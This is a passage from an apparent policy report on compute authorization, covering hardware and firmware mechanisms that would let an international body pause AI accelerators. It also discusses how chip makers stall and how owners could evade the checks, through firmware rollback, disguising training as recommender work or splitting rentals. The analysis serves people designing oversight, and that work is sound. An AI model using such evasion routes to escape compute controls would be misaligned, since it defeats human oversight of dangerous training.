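Suppose every accelerator sold after the start date carries the mechanism and no older one does. If world compute doubles every *D* months and nobody retires any chips, the share of compute without the mechanism after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/*D*). According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's installed computing power has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling about every 10 months. If world compute grows at that rate, the mechanism would cover 90% of it after about 33 months and 99% after about 66.

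Growth has been faster lately. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on October 29, 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so it doubles about every nine months. With *D* = 9, the mechanism reaches 90% after 30 months and 99% after 60.

The nine-month figure describes new sales, while the formula needs the growth of the total stock, but the difference is small. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so chips sold that year made up two thirds of it. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, coverage reaches 90% about a month earlier than the formula predicts.

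Faster growth helps the body, because new chips make up most of the total compute sooner. If growth slowed to one doubling every 18 months, reaching 90% coverage would take 60 months. Growth was about sixfold a year in 2023 and has since slowed.

Delaying the start date by 12 months multiplies the share of compute without the mechanism at any later date by one year's growth in compute. That factor is 2.3 if compute doubles every 10 months and 2.5 if it doubles every nine. At the nine-month rate, 25% of compute would lack the mechanism 30 months after the original start date, instead of 10%.

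If the body switched off every chip that has the mechanism, only chips sold before the start date would keep running. The world would return to roughly the amount of compute it had on that date, however much companies had built since. Setting the start date a year later would leave 2.5 times as much compute running. Buterin's target is a 90–99% cut, but someone worried about what a reckless developer could still do would care more about the amount of compute left than the percentage removed.

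The formula also assumes that every designer takes part. If 5% of new compute comes from designers that don't, the uncovered share is 5% plus 95% of what the formula gives, and 90% coverage takes 38 months instead of 30. If 10% of new compute stays outside, coverage never quite reaches 90%. Google's TPUs are already nearly a fifth of the world total, and Epoch AI found that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's main chip partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

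Retirements would speed up coverage slightly because old chips retire first, though Epoch AI thinks they have little effect on the total. Installation could delay coverage, because Epoch counts chips when they are delivered and operators may need more time to bring them online. If that takes three months, coverage of running compute lags three months behind the formula.

### Comparing the wait with the danger

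A firmware update can shorten the wait by adding the mechanism to chips that people already own. Each time the update halves the number of old chips without the mechanism, the wait falls by one doubling time, or nine months. Some old chips will lack the protected memory and signature checks that the update needs, some owners won't install it, and sites without a network connection may take longer to update.

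The dates below assume that designers start work in January 2027, that all of them take part, and that compute keeps doubling every nine months.

| Route | Time until chips ship with the mechanism | Old chips updated | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, full success | 12 months | All | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Firmware, partial success | 12 months | Half | October 2029 | April 2032 |
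| New circuits, fastest estimate | 12 months | None | July 2030 | January 2033 |
| New circuits, slowest estimate | 48 months | None | July 2033 | January 2036 |

The date when a pause might be needed is far less certain than any of these. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that frontier laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027–2028. If they do so that early, only a firmware update that reached nearly every existing chip would arrive in time. But those years are the early end of a range, and a body that expected the danger in the late 2030s could wait for better hardware.

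The body has to choose a start date before it knows which forecast is right. The choice also affects bargaining, because the sooner officials expect the danger, the more they lose with each month of delay and the more they will concede to get a working check. A firm will know this if officials say publicly that the danger is near.

### Fixing flaws and replacing keys

Microsoft's experience with Secure Boot shows how much work it takes to maintain a signed check across many machines. Secure Boot is a firmware feature in most modern PCs that lets only software with a trusted signature load before Windows starts. The PC recognizes trusted signatures using certificates, which are signed files that contain public keys. Microsoft issued the original set in 2011. Certificates expire because a key used for many years gives attackers more chances to misuse it. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate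 expiration and CA updates* lists expiry dates from June 24 to October 19, 2026.

Microsoft had known the dates for 15 years and had been replacing the certificates since 2024, as Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reported. It still didn't finish in time. In May a Microsoft employee told customers in the company's online forum that the dates were "hard deadlines". In July, three weeks after the first expiry, Microsoft said it would keep installing the new certificates over the coming months.

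Microsoft had trouble partly because it depended on other firms. Some PCs needed new firmware from their manufacturer before they could take the new certificates, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026). The manufacturers decided which models would get it. Kundu's *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired* reports that Dell left out machines whose support ended before 2026, HP left out PCs released in 2018 or earlier, and Lenovo left out some older products. An authorizing body could have the same problem with two groups of firms, since it would need NVIDIA for the firmware and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro for parts of the machine around the GPU.

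A PC that missed the change still starts and runs normally, but it doesn't get new protection for the startup process, including additions to the list of boot programs that it must reject. The list is needed because fixing a boot program doesn't cancel the signature on the faulty version. BlackLotus, malicious software that researchers analyzed in 2023, could get past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines. In January 2022, Microsoft had fixed the flaw that BlackLotus used, but attackers supplied an older copy of the boot program, which still had a valid signature.

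The same trick would work on an accelerator that accepted any firmware NVIDIA had ever signed. An owner could reinstall an old version whose license check has a flaw that was later fixed. Petrie and Aarne describe the standard defense, rollback protection, in which the chip stores a version number in secure memory and won't run older firmware. Chips often keep that number in fuses, which are scarce and which Petrie's design also uses to record licenses. Before setting a patching rule, the body would have to ask NVIDIA how many times the stored number can be increased.

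Microsoft has a second key change coming, with worse consequences for machines that miss it. Some of the certificates behind Windows Update expire in 2027, and PCs without the right updates by then could stop receiving security fixes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*). Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026) gives May 17 and June 19 as the deadlines for supported machines that update directly from Microsoft. A machine that misses this change may no longer be able to get the repair through Windows Update.

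The consequences would be worse for compute authorization. If the body changed its signing key, a chip without the new public key would reject every new license and stop once it had used up its allowance. The body can prevent most of this by having designers put several public keys into the firmware from the beginning. It would sign with one key and store the private halves of the others offline. If the first key leaked or expired, the body could switch to the second without waiting for NVIDIA to write an update and for owners to install it.

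Accelerators should be easier to maintain than PCs because a handful of models account for most AI compute and professional staff run them. By contrast, a Microsoft executive described the Secure Boot change as covering "millions of unique device configurations". But PC owners generally want their security to work, while some accelerator owners would prefer not to receive an update that closed a hole in the license check.

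The body could get reluctant owners to install repaired firmware by renewing licenses only for chips whose attestation shows it. This doesn't work on a designer that is reluctant to make the repair. If NVIDIA takes four months to fix a serious flaw, the body must either keep licensing chips it knows are vulnerable or stop the machines of customers who have done nothing wrong. NVIDIA would know that stopping those machines is almost impossible, so the body needs a patch deadline that binds the designer and carries its own penalty.

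### When an approval doesn't arrive

Weekly approvals can also fail to arrive because of ordinary problems, such as a broken server, an expired website certificate or a strike at one of the signing institutions. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, one idle day for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost $4.8 million. A cloud company would want to know who would cover that loss, and would probably ask for a long grace period before accepting the scheme.

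Storing one spare license on each chip protects against scattered delivery failures. If delivery fails for one chip in 100,000 in any week, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose about one chip a week, which can interrupt a training run spread across all of them. With a spare, a chip stops only after two failures in a row, which would happen in that cluster about once in 100,000 weeks. But this assumes that failures are independent. If the body's signing system breaks down, no chip receives a new license, and the spare gives engineers only one more week to repair the system.

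Because stored licenses also delay an emergency pause, the body could have two ways to stop chips. A signed stop order would take effect as soon as a chip received it, while a chip that received no new licenses would stop only after, say, four weeks. Cooperative data centers would shut down within hours, and an owner who blocked the stop order could keep the chips running for four weeks at most. This changes Buterin's scheme, since one signatory could no longer cause an immediate pause just by not signing. The signatories would have to agree on who may issue the stop order.

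Someone also has to be on call in case a firmware fault halts thousands of chips. NVIDIA's engineers would be repairing the fault while the company's largest customers phoned the body to demand an exemption.

### Deadlines under the wiretap law of 1994

The United States has tried before to make private firms build a government function into equipment on a fixed schedule. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telephone carriers to ensure that police with legal authority could tap calls on new digital networks. Carriers had four years to comply, and equipment makers had to supply the necessary changes within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price.

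Congress let the industry write the technical standard, and a carrier that followed it counted as complying. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, could step in if the standard fell short. The industry adopted its standard only in December 1997, ten months before the deadline. The FBI said the standard left out functions the law required, and privacy groups said it gave the police too much.

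In March 1998 AT&T Wireless and two equipment makers, Lucent and Ericsson, asked the FCC for two more years. Carriers said they couldn't buy compliant equipment because nobody sold it. Manufacturers said they needed about two years after the standard was settled to develop and test the equipment, and that the dispute with the FBI kept the standard unsettled. In September the FCC moved the deadline for the whole industry to June 30, 2000.

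| What carriers had to provide | Original date | Later date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The industry's basic wiretap standard | October 25, 1998 | June 30, 2000 | No compliant equipment on the market |
| Six extra functions that the FBI wanted | September 30, 2001 | June 30, 2002 | A court sent four of them back to the FCC for better reasons |
| Interception of packet data | September 30, 2001 | November 19, 2001, with extensions for many carriers into 2004 | Carriers said that technical solutions weren't ready |
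| Broadband and internet telephone services | May 14, 2007 | No change | The FCC held to the date |

The first extension is good evidence that the FCC depended on the industry without being captured by it. The act favored the government because it didn't excuse anyone for the lack of a standard. The FCC granted the extension because it would otherwise have had to punish carriers for failing to install something they couldn't buy. It would probably have granted it even if the industry had employed no lobbyists, and the extension was about four months shorter than the companies had asked for.

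It is harder to say whether the firms needed the time. If development took two years from a standard adopted in December 1997, June 2000 was a fair date. But the industry was writing that standard, so its members partly controlled when the two years began. The government made things worse by missing its own deadline. The FBI was due to tell carriers by October 1995 how many simultaneous wiretaps to plan for, but it didn't publish the final notice until March 1998. Until then, carriers could reasonably object to designing equipment without knowing the capacity it needed.

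CALEA's section on court orders also addressed the problem of firms starting late. A judge could order a firm to comply if compliance was achievable with available technology, or would have been achievable "if timely action had been taken". The separate provision on extensions had no such wording, and the extensions determined when firms had to comply. The Chip Security Act has the same weakness as CALEA's extension provision because it tests feasibility at the date of enactment.

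The comparison with chips is imperfect. In 1994 hundreds of carriers bought equipment from several manufacturers and could in principle change suppliers, which an operator with a building full of NVIDIA GPUs can't do. But a single chip designer doesn't need to negotiate a standard with its rivals before it starts work, so the main excuse for the first CALEA delay would be weaker.

### Telling slow work from stalling

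If a real engineering problem is behind a company's time estimate, its engineers can usually name the obstacle, such as a test that fails when one chip in a large cluster halts, and an outside laboratory can reproduce the failure. The estimate also changes with the amount of work. If NVIDIA says it needs nine months to update all its chips and still nine months to update only the newest, the date probably isn't based on the work required.

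A firm is more likely to be stalling if the countdown starts with an event it controls, as it did with the wiretap standard, or if it already sells a similar function to customers who want it. NVIDIA announced its location tool in December 2025 and released it generally in May 2026, so about five months is a benchmark for software. A check that can stop a chip needs more testing than a tool that only reads data, so a longer estimate may be reasonable, but the firm would need to explain one several times longer.

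A firm that asks for an extension may need 18 months to finish the work and may also have waited a year before assigning anyone to it. Officials who ask only whether the remaining work is real will grant the extension every time.

Dated milestones make a late start visible. The body could require a detailed design after two months, a working check on one chip after four, a pilot in one data center after eight and general release after twelve. Each step would end in something an inspector can watch working. A firm that planned to ask for more time in month eleven would first have to miss an inexpensive early step, while the body still had time to hire outside engineers or reduce the scope of the work.

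Interim measures reduce the harm of waiting, which weakens the firm's bargaining power. Cloud operators can check customers and suspend accounts now, and inspectors can count chips. In the earlier invented example, the body lost 10 units a month and conceded 150. If customer checks recovered 4 of those 10 units, its total loss would fall from 360 to 216 and the concession to 78. But officials may grow used to the interim measures and let the firm put off the permanent one.

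The last remedy is to decide in advance what happens if the firm misses the date. In 1984, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by fixed dates, and banned companies from burying untreated waste if the agency missed those dates. This gave firms that might have gained from delay a reason to want the standards on time. The agency issued the last set in May 1990, as the final deadline arrived.

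An automatic ban on sales of unequipped chips would copy that design, but a ban on NVIDIA's products would be under pressure from its first day, and Congress could repeal it as easily as it passed it. A smaller penalty may work better because politicians could leave it in place. Suppose that the invented example has a fee of 5 units for every month the check is late, in addition to the two-month ban, and that the delay lasts the full 36 months the body would need to replace the firm. The firm's loss rises from 60 to 240, and the body's concession falls from 150 to 60. The fee would have to start automatically, since an official who must choose to impose it can also agree to postpone it.

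## Drawing the scope and granting exemptions

A chip company that can't change a rule's start date can still ask the authorizing body to leave some of its products or customers out of the rule. Under Buterin's proposal for weekly signatures, the signing bodies couldn't make an exception for one army's data center, because they can't approve it without approving every other machine.

This protection covers only chips that leave the factory with a working check. In *d/acc*, Buterin applies the check to "industrial-scale (but not consumer)" hardware but gives no threshold for industrial scale. He expects people to resist extending it to consumer devices because connecting every week would be a chore. The same chore gives owners of large machines a reason to argue that theirs aren't industrial. With shared signatures, arguments about exemptions therefore happen earlier, when officials define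 which products need the check and makers decide which chips to ship with it.

### Armies, in-house chips and the register

Buterin worries about military exemptions, which he expects would extend to companies that work closely with the armed forces. Under his scheme a defense ministry couldn't get a private signature, but it could order chips without the mechanism. The amount of compute exempted would depend on whether the exemption covers machines or companies. Machines that do only military work are probably a small share of the world's compute, although governments don't publish the figure. Companies that work with the military own a great deal of the world's compute. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five hyperscalers.

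Many product rules apply only when someone sells or ships the product, so they can miss chips that a cloud company designs for itself. Google, for example, can install a TPU in its own data center and rent out the computing power. The Chip Security Act's requirement applies to chips that someone exports or moves within a foreign country, so it would not cover a TPU in one of Google's American data centers. An authorizing body could close this gap by regulating the operation of a chip instead of its sale.

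Somebody also has to count the chips that run without the authorization check. With shared signatures, the authorizing body can approve the world's accelerators without knowing who owns them, but it needs a register of exempt chips to know how much computing a pause would stop. The July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to record the location and current user of each covered chip that is exported, and to make license holders supply the details. The draft doesn't direct the Secretary to impose anything on companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC. These companies know how many chips of each design they have made, so their production figures would be the best way to verify what designers report about exempt chips.

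### What an exemption costs

If exempt chips make up a share *e* of the world's compute and keep running when the body orders a pause, the pause can cut compute by at most 1 − *e*, even if every other chip stops. Buterin's target of a 90–99% cut therefore allows exemptions of at most 10% of compute, or 1% if the target is 99%. In the table, the shares for Google and the hyperscalers come from Epoch AI's estimates, and the first row is hypothetical.

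| What the rule leaves out | Share of world compute, *e* | Largest possible cut | Compute still running, compared with a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reserve for safety-critical uses | 2% | 98% | One fifth as much |
| The most that a 90% target allows | 10% | 90% | The same |
| Google's TPUs | About 19% | About 81% | Almost twice as much |
| All of Google's accelerators | About 25% | About 75% | 2.5 times as much |
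| All accelerators of the five hyperscalers | 71% | 29% | About 7 times as much |

An exemption for chips that hyperscalers design for themselves would make the target impossible to meet. Google's TPUs alone amount to almost twice the allowance, and Amazon also designs accelerators.

Exempt chips also count toward the 10%, along with chips that predate the mechanism. If the body exempts 4%, the older chips must fall to 6.25% of the remainder before a pause can reach 90%. If compute doubles every nine months, that would take 36 months instead of 30, the same delay as starting six months later.

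An exempt share of chips that looks safe at the start may not stay safe. If exempt chips begin at 5% of the total and triple every year while the rest grow 2.3-fold, they pass 10% in under three years. This can happen when an exemption covers a named product or company, because the owner can keep buying, but not when it covers a fixed number of chips.

The percentage also doesn't show who uses the remaining compute. Suppose a laboratory uses 3% of the world's compute before a pause, and exempt operators own 8%. With its rivals' machines switched off, the laboratory could try to rent the whole 8% and end up with more compute than it had before. The world total would have fallen by 92%, yet the most worrying training run could go faster. To prevent this, the body would have to limit what exempt chips may do, and it would depend on operators to see how rented chips are used.

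### Chips that fit under the line

Any workable definition of industrial-scale hardware will probably include a numerical threshold, and export controls have shown how quickly a designer can adapt a chip to stay below one. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licenses to sell China chips that reached limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. NVIDIA's A100 reached both limits. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800, a similarly modified version of the H100, followed in 2023.

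BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, extending the license requirement to the A800 and H800. The revised rule dropped the data-exchange limit and relied instead on total processing performance (TPP) and TPP per unit of chip area. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 and far below the H100's roughly 15,800. But TPP doesn't count memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which matters a great deal for running a finished AI model. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, she would control it the very next day. NVIDIA sold the H20 for about a year before the Commerce Department restricted it in April 2025.

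Under the 2023 rule, the same limits also covered NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a video game card with a TPP above 4,800, and the company responded with a slightly slower version for China. A performance limit can therefore cover a gaming card and leave out a useful data-center chip. The July draft of the Chip Security Act would let the Secretary narrow the rule to products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". Sellers decide how to market their products, though, so a buyer could fill a building with cards advertised for something else. A limit on how many chips one owner runs together would be harder for a designer to avoid, but the body would have to find the owners.

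NVIDIA could design the A800 and the H20 to fit the export rules without lobbying, because BIS had published the limits. BIS could also rewrite the limits without NVIDIA's help, so NVIDIA had no hold-up power. But each redesign gave NVIDIA about a year of sales before the rules changed, and chips sold in that year stay in use long afterward. An authorizing body could shorten that delay if it were able to add a product to the scheme by notifying the maker, without writing a new rule.

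### The H200 licenses

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the government would license the H200 for sale to China, although its total processing performance (TPP) matches the H100's and is more than six times the limit that the H20 stayed under. According to people familiar with their thinking, cited in *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025), White House officials expected the sales to slow Huawei's progress and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, with approved buyers about 18 months behind the state of the art.

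BIS published the terms on January 13, 2026, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). An applicant must show that the sale won't reduce the chip production available to American customers and that the buyer has compliance procedures, including customer screening. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product. China may not use the chips for military purposes or import more than half the number sold to American customers, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. NVIDIA called the policy a thoughtful balance.

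The individual licenses contained further conditions, and NVIDIA negotiated over them. The government was ready to let ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, buy H200s, but in early February NVIDIA had not accepted the know-your-customer term as drafted. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) relays this from Reuters, which cited one unnamed person. A know-your-customer duty requires a seller to check who the buyer is and how the buyer will use the product, in this case to keep the chips from China's military.

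Semafor gave a fuller account in November, relayed by the website Freedom Bunker. The draft required sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping, and it required vetting for any purchase above a few thousand chips. On a January call with more than a dozen officials, Tim Teter reportedly said that Trump wanted to move fast and called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer. NVIDIA reportedly pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips, which would have let it sell 10,000 H200s to a buyer without the vetting the draft required.

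BIS answered that such talks with individual companies are routine, that agencies often adjust license terms when a company raises a reasonable business objection, and that the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State approve the final versions. That is a fair defense of talking to the applicant, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the lower threshold.

NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter gave testimony to Congress in December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler sent Teter the draft conditions and later asked him to explain the Chinese buyers' position to several agencies on a call. Teter had collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. The companies also asked NVIDIA to sell through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New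 Matrix, which the committee describes as reported Chinese front companies. When the interviewers raised reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered.

The committee claims in its heading for this item that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, but the details below it establish only that the companies offered edits and that Teter passed on their views. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that it wasn't clear whether Commerce adopted any of the changes. Neither Commerce nor NVIDIA immediately responded to Reuters. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, but not ByteDance, as companies that back China's military.

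Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, drew harsher conclusions from the same interview. He says Teter knew of no checks by NVIDIA on H200s after they were shipped to China, according to Infobae's *Empresas chinas habrían influido en las condiciones de EEUU para la venta* (2026). He also alleges that the government wrote the rules for NVIDIA alone but presented them as industry-wide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*. Even if NVIDIA shaped the terms, AMD could use them too. The January policy also covers AMD's MI325X, and the nearly 900,000 chips that the administration approved for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026 included some from AMD.

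Meeks also claims that the administration got around the constitutional ban on export taxes by having chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for a security review, which made them subject to a 25% import tariff on the way to China. If he is right, the review that BIS presents as a test of performance and security also let the government collect revenue. Officials who later reviewed such a condition would have trouble judging whether to keep it, because its stated purpose would be only part of the reason for it.

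It's uncertain whether the vetting term changed at all. Even without lobbying, NVIDIA could have refused the license by not signing. A refusal had some force because the White House wanted the sales and only NVIDIA could supply H200s. But NVIDIA wanted the sales too, and BIS or a hired auditor could vet customers. If the threshold did rise, the likelier cause is access to officials, since a company lawyer was citing the president's wishes to those drafting it. Even if every allegation is true, the H200 case is much better evidence of ordinary influence than of dependence on NVIDIA.

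Beijing's reluctance then blocked most of the trade. By mid-May the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but NVIDIA had delivered none, according to Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Some H200s arrived later; a Chinese university on a US export blacklist bought some in October. NVIDIA has since stopped selling licensed H200s, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

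### Owners who certify their own chips

A rule can also cover a company in full but accept the company's own certification. Under the July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, one acceptable safeguard is a periodic certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all its covered chips. The Secretary must first find that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them. The original bill apparently required makers to outfit each chip with a mechanism, but the draft would let the safeguard be an arrangement around the chip instead. Company attestations were still among the permitted methods in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. Rehman notes that Commerce would decide which method to require.

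Letting large companies certify their own chip counts makes sense for catching smugglers. Microsoft has little reason to lose track of its own servers, and inspectors' time is better spent on little-known resellers. Certification has some force because lying to a federal agency is a crime and many employees of a large company would know if the count was false. But it does nothing about rented access, since a company could truthfully account for every chip in a Malaysian data center while a Chinese customer used all of them from Shenzhen.

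Under compute authorization the same term would be much riskier, because a hyperscaler that trains AI would be certifying that it had stopped its own training run. If all five hyperscalers could certify themselves, a chip-level check would directly enforce a cut of at most 29%. The rest of the cut would depend on their honesty and on the penalties for lying. NVIDIA's tracking requirement, which applies to neoclouds outside the United States, also leaves these owners out.

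No public record shows who asked for the certification option. Officials could have thought of it without lobbying, because owners have daily access to their machines and Commerce has few inspectors. But Commerce needs the owner's word only for chips that can't sign their own reports. For newer chips that can, it could require the signed report and treat the certification as a supplement. Letting owners certify those chips instead would be a convenience to them, and officials ought to be able to give a separate reason for it.

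### Cloud operators who must know their customers

The remote-access rule of November 2026 depends even more on what companies know. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to an operator's own leases to such companies.

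"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. It must find out whether the data center's customers are directly or indirectly Chinese-owned, and keep records of the data center's own checks. If the operator can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Each company relies on the next one's answer, and the operator at the end relies on what its customer says about who owns it.

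Operators can stay under this limit much as NVIDIA's chips did. The count covers one data center, or several that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS would count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A customer might also rent 700 H100s from each of a dozen unconnected operators and so have 8,400, apparently without any operator needing a license. Each operator's count would be correct, and only a central register of leases would reveal the total.

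One of the rule's several exemptions covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because BIS thinks they don't pose the same threat. Recommenders run on the same accelerators as language models, so the operator must judge which one a customer is running. Classifiers that recognize AI training have worked only when customers cooperated, and a customer that wanted to train a forbidden model would have reason to disguise it as a recommender.

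Other exemptions depend on who the buyer is. The rule adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports. The United Arab Emirates has a similar exemption for preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An American agency can reasonably trust companies that American courts can reach. But an international body that copied the exemption would be asking other countries to accept controls that exempted most of the world's compute.

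The rule also shows the risk of leaving the scope unclear. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, without stating whether this covered renting the chips to one. Companies built data centers across Southeast Asia, partly to supply such rentals, before BIS settled the question. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording prohibited the rentals all along, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But it had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

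Lobbying may explain part of that long silence. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the administration had resisted new limits on foreign access before the NVIDIA scandal. It issued this rule within days of Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive, which lasted 11 days. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual disclosure for an agency to make about its own rule. WilmerHale takes it as a sign of disagreement inside the government. BIS also had a legal reason to wait, since it had backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently believing it needed one. But Congress hadn't passed that bill when the rule appeared, so a change in the law can't explain the shift in November.

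Even without lobbying, BIS would have had to rely on data center operators to identify their customers. The current text is open for comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the limit and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The comments will be public, except for business secrets, so outsiders will be able to compare the industry's requests with the changes BIS makes. Nobody can make that comparison for the H200 terms.

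### Hospitals, radar and other good reasons

Some exemptions make a scheme better. NVIDIA has objected that a kill switch could reach hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, but in most cases a sensible definition would leave out such equipment because its chips aren't data-center accelerators. Diagnostic software that a hospital runs in a cloud data center is harder to exempt, because it uses the same kind of chip that trains AI models. A pause that stopped those chips could injure patients, and officials who knew this might never dare to withhold their signatures. Exempting such uses would be better even if it reduced the cut from 100% to 98%, provided it made officials willing to carry out the pause.

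Under Buterin's shared signatures, the body would have to plan for the hospital before anyone made the chips. It could, for example, build a reserve of accelerators that check for a separate signature, which the three bodies would keep issuing during a pause. They could still stop the reserve if someone misused it, which they couldn't do with chips shipped with no mechanism. The body could fix the number of chips, publish the sites and spread the chips over small clusters that would be of little use for training a frontier model. Exempting the hospital is easier with named licenses, because the body can keep renewing the hospital's license.

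Applicants would still have a reason to stretch the category. If one hospital rents a rack in a large data center, the operator may ask the body to exempt the whole building. The body could require each applicant to show what would fail if its machines stopped for a month, have outside engineers check the answer, and let every exemption expire unless the owner renews it. But it would rely on the operator to say whether the hospital's software can move to a separate rack, how long the move would take, and what else in the building depends on the same network. Officials want a hospital exemption, so one would exist without any lobbying, but the operator's answers would partly determine how many other customers it protected.

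## Making the authorizing body less dependent

The authorizing body has to accept an operator's account of its hospital customers because it has nobody on site to check. A chip designer is harder to deal with because even if the body's own engineers proved NVIDIA's date wrong, the chips would still need NVIDIA's signature. Remedies either move one of the firm's jobs to someone else or let the body check how the firm does it. They improve the body's bargaining position mainly by shortening the replacement time, and most work only on future chips.

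### A second processor beside the chip

Petrie's offline license relied on NVIDIA's firmware to do the checking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving that job to separate hardware, an approach called flexHEG. Each AI chip, or a small group of them, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small guarantee processor. In the strongest design, data and instructions can reach the AI chip only through this processor. To enforce a weekly authorization, the processor would hold the authorizing body's public key, check each approval against it, and pass data to the chip until the approval expired. The AI chip could keep NVIDIA's ordinary firmware, because that firmware would play no part in the check.

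The enclosure keeps an owner from cutting out the guarantee processor. One design wraps the hardware in a mesh of fine conductors and continuously measures the mesh's resistance. If someone drills through, the resistance changes and the system erases the secret keys inside. The system can also ruin the AI chip by blowing fuses in it. Petrie and colleagues keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which meets part of NVIDIA's objection to kill switches. The rest of the objection still applies because a guarantee processor also switches the chip off when it blocks data for lack of an approval.

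Who sets the rules depends on whose public keys the guarantee processor trusts. An owner who controls the keys might use the processor only to prove to outsiders how much computing went into a model, without showing them the model. A quorum of states could make it block training runs above an agreed size, or have it only sign reports and leave any punishment to governments. To keep the rules current, the processor would block the chip unless the owner installed a newly signed update at set intervals, perhaps every three months.

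Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to build such guarantees, and these differ greatly in how much they need the chip maker.

| Version | What changes | Whose help it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | New circuits on the chip or its board | The designer's, throughout | Future chips only |
| Retrofitted | A plug-in card or a replacement network card | The operator's, and the designer's for full access to the chip | Easier for an owner to detach |
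| Firmware | New code for processors already on the accelerator | The maker that signs that component's firmware, usually the designer | Only as secure as the existing hardware |
| Software | A program on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators | The operator's, plus the makers' keys for proof | Can show what ran, but can't stop an owner from running something else |

The retrofitted version offers the most independence. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising part for outsiders to modify, because it carries the traffic between servers and buyers can already replace it, as Amazon does in its version of NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack. But GPUs inside that rack exchange data over NVIDIA's own links, so 72 of them could work together without their traffic passing through the card. The card could in principle read the GPUs' memory as well, but when Petrie and Aarne wrote,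 NVIDIA's security mode blocked other firms' devices from doing so, and only NVIDIA could change that. Placing the guarantee processor farther from the GPU therefore makes the body less dependent on NVIDIA but limits what the processor can monitor.

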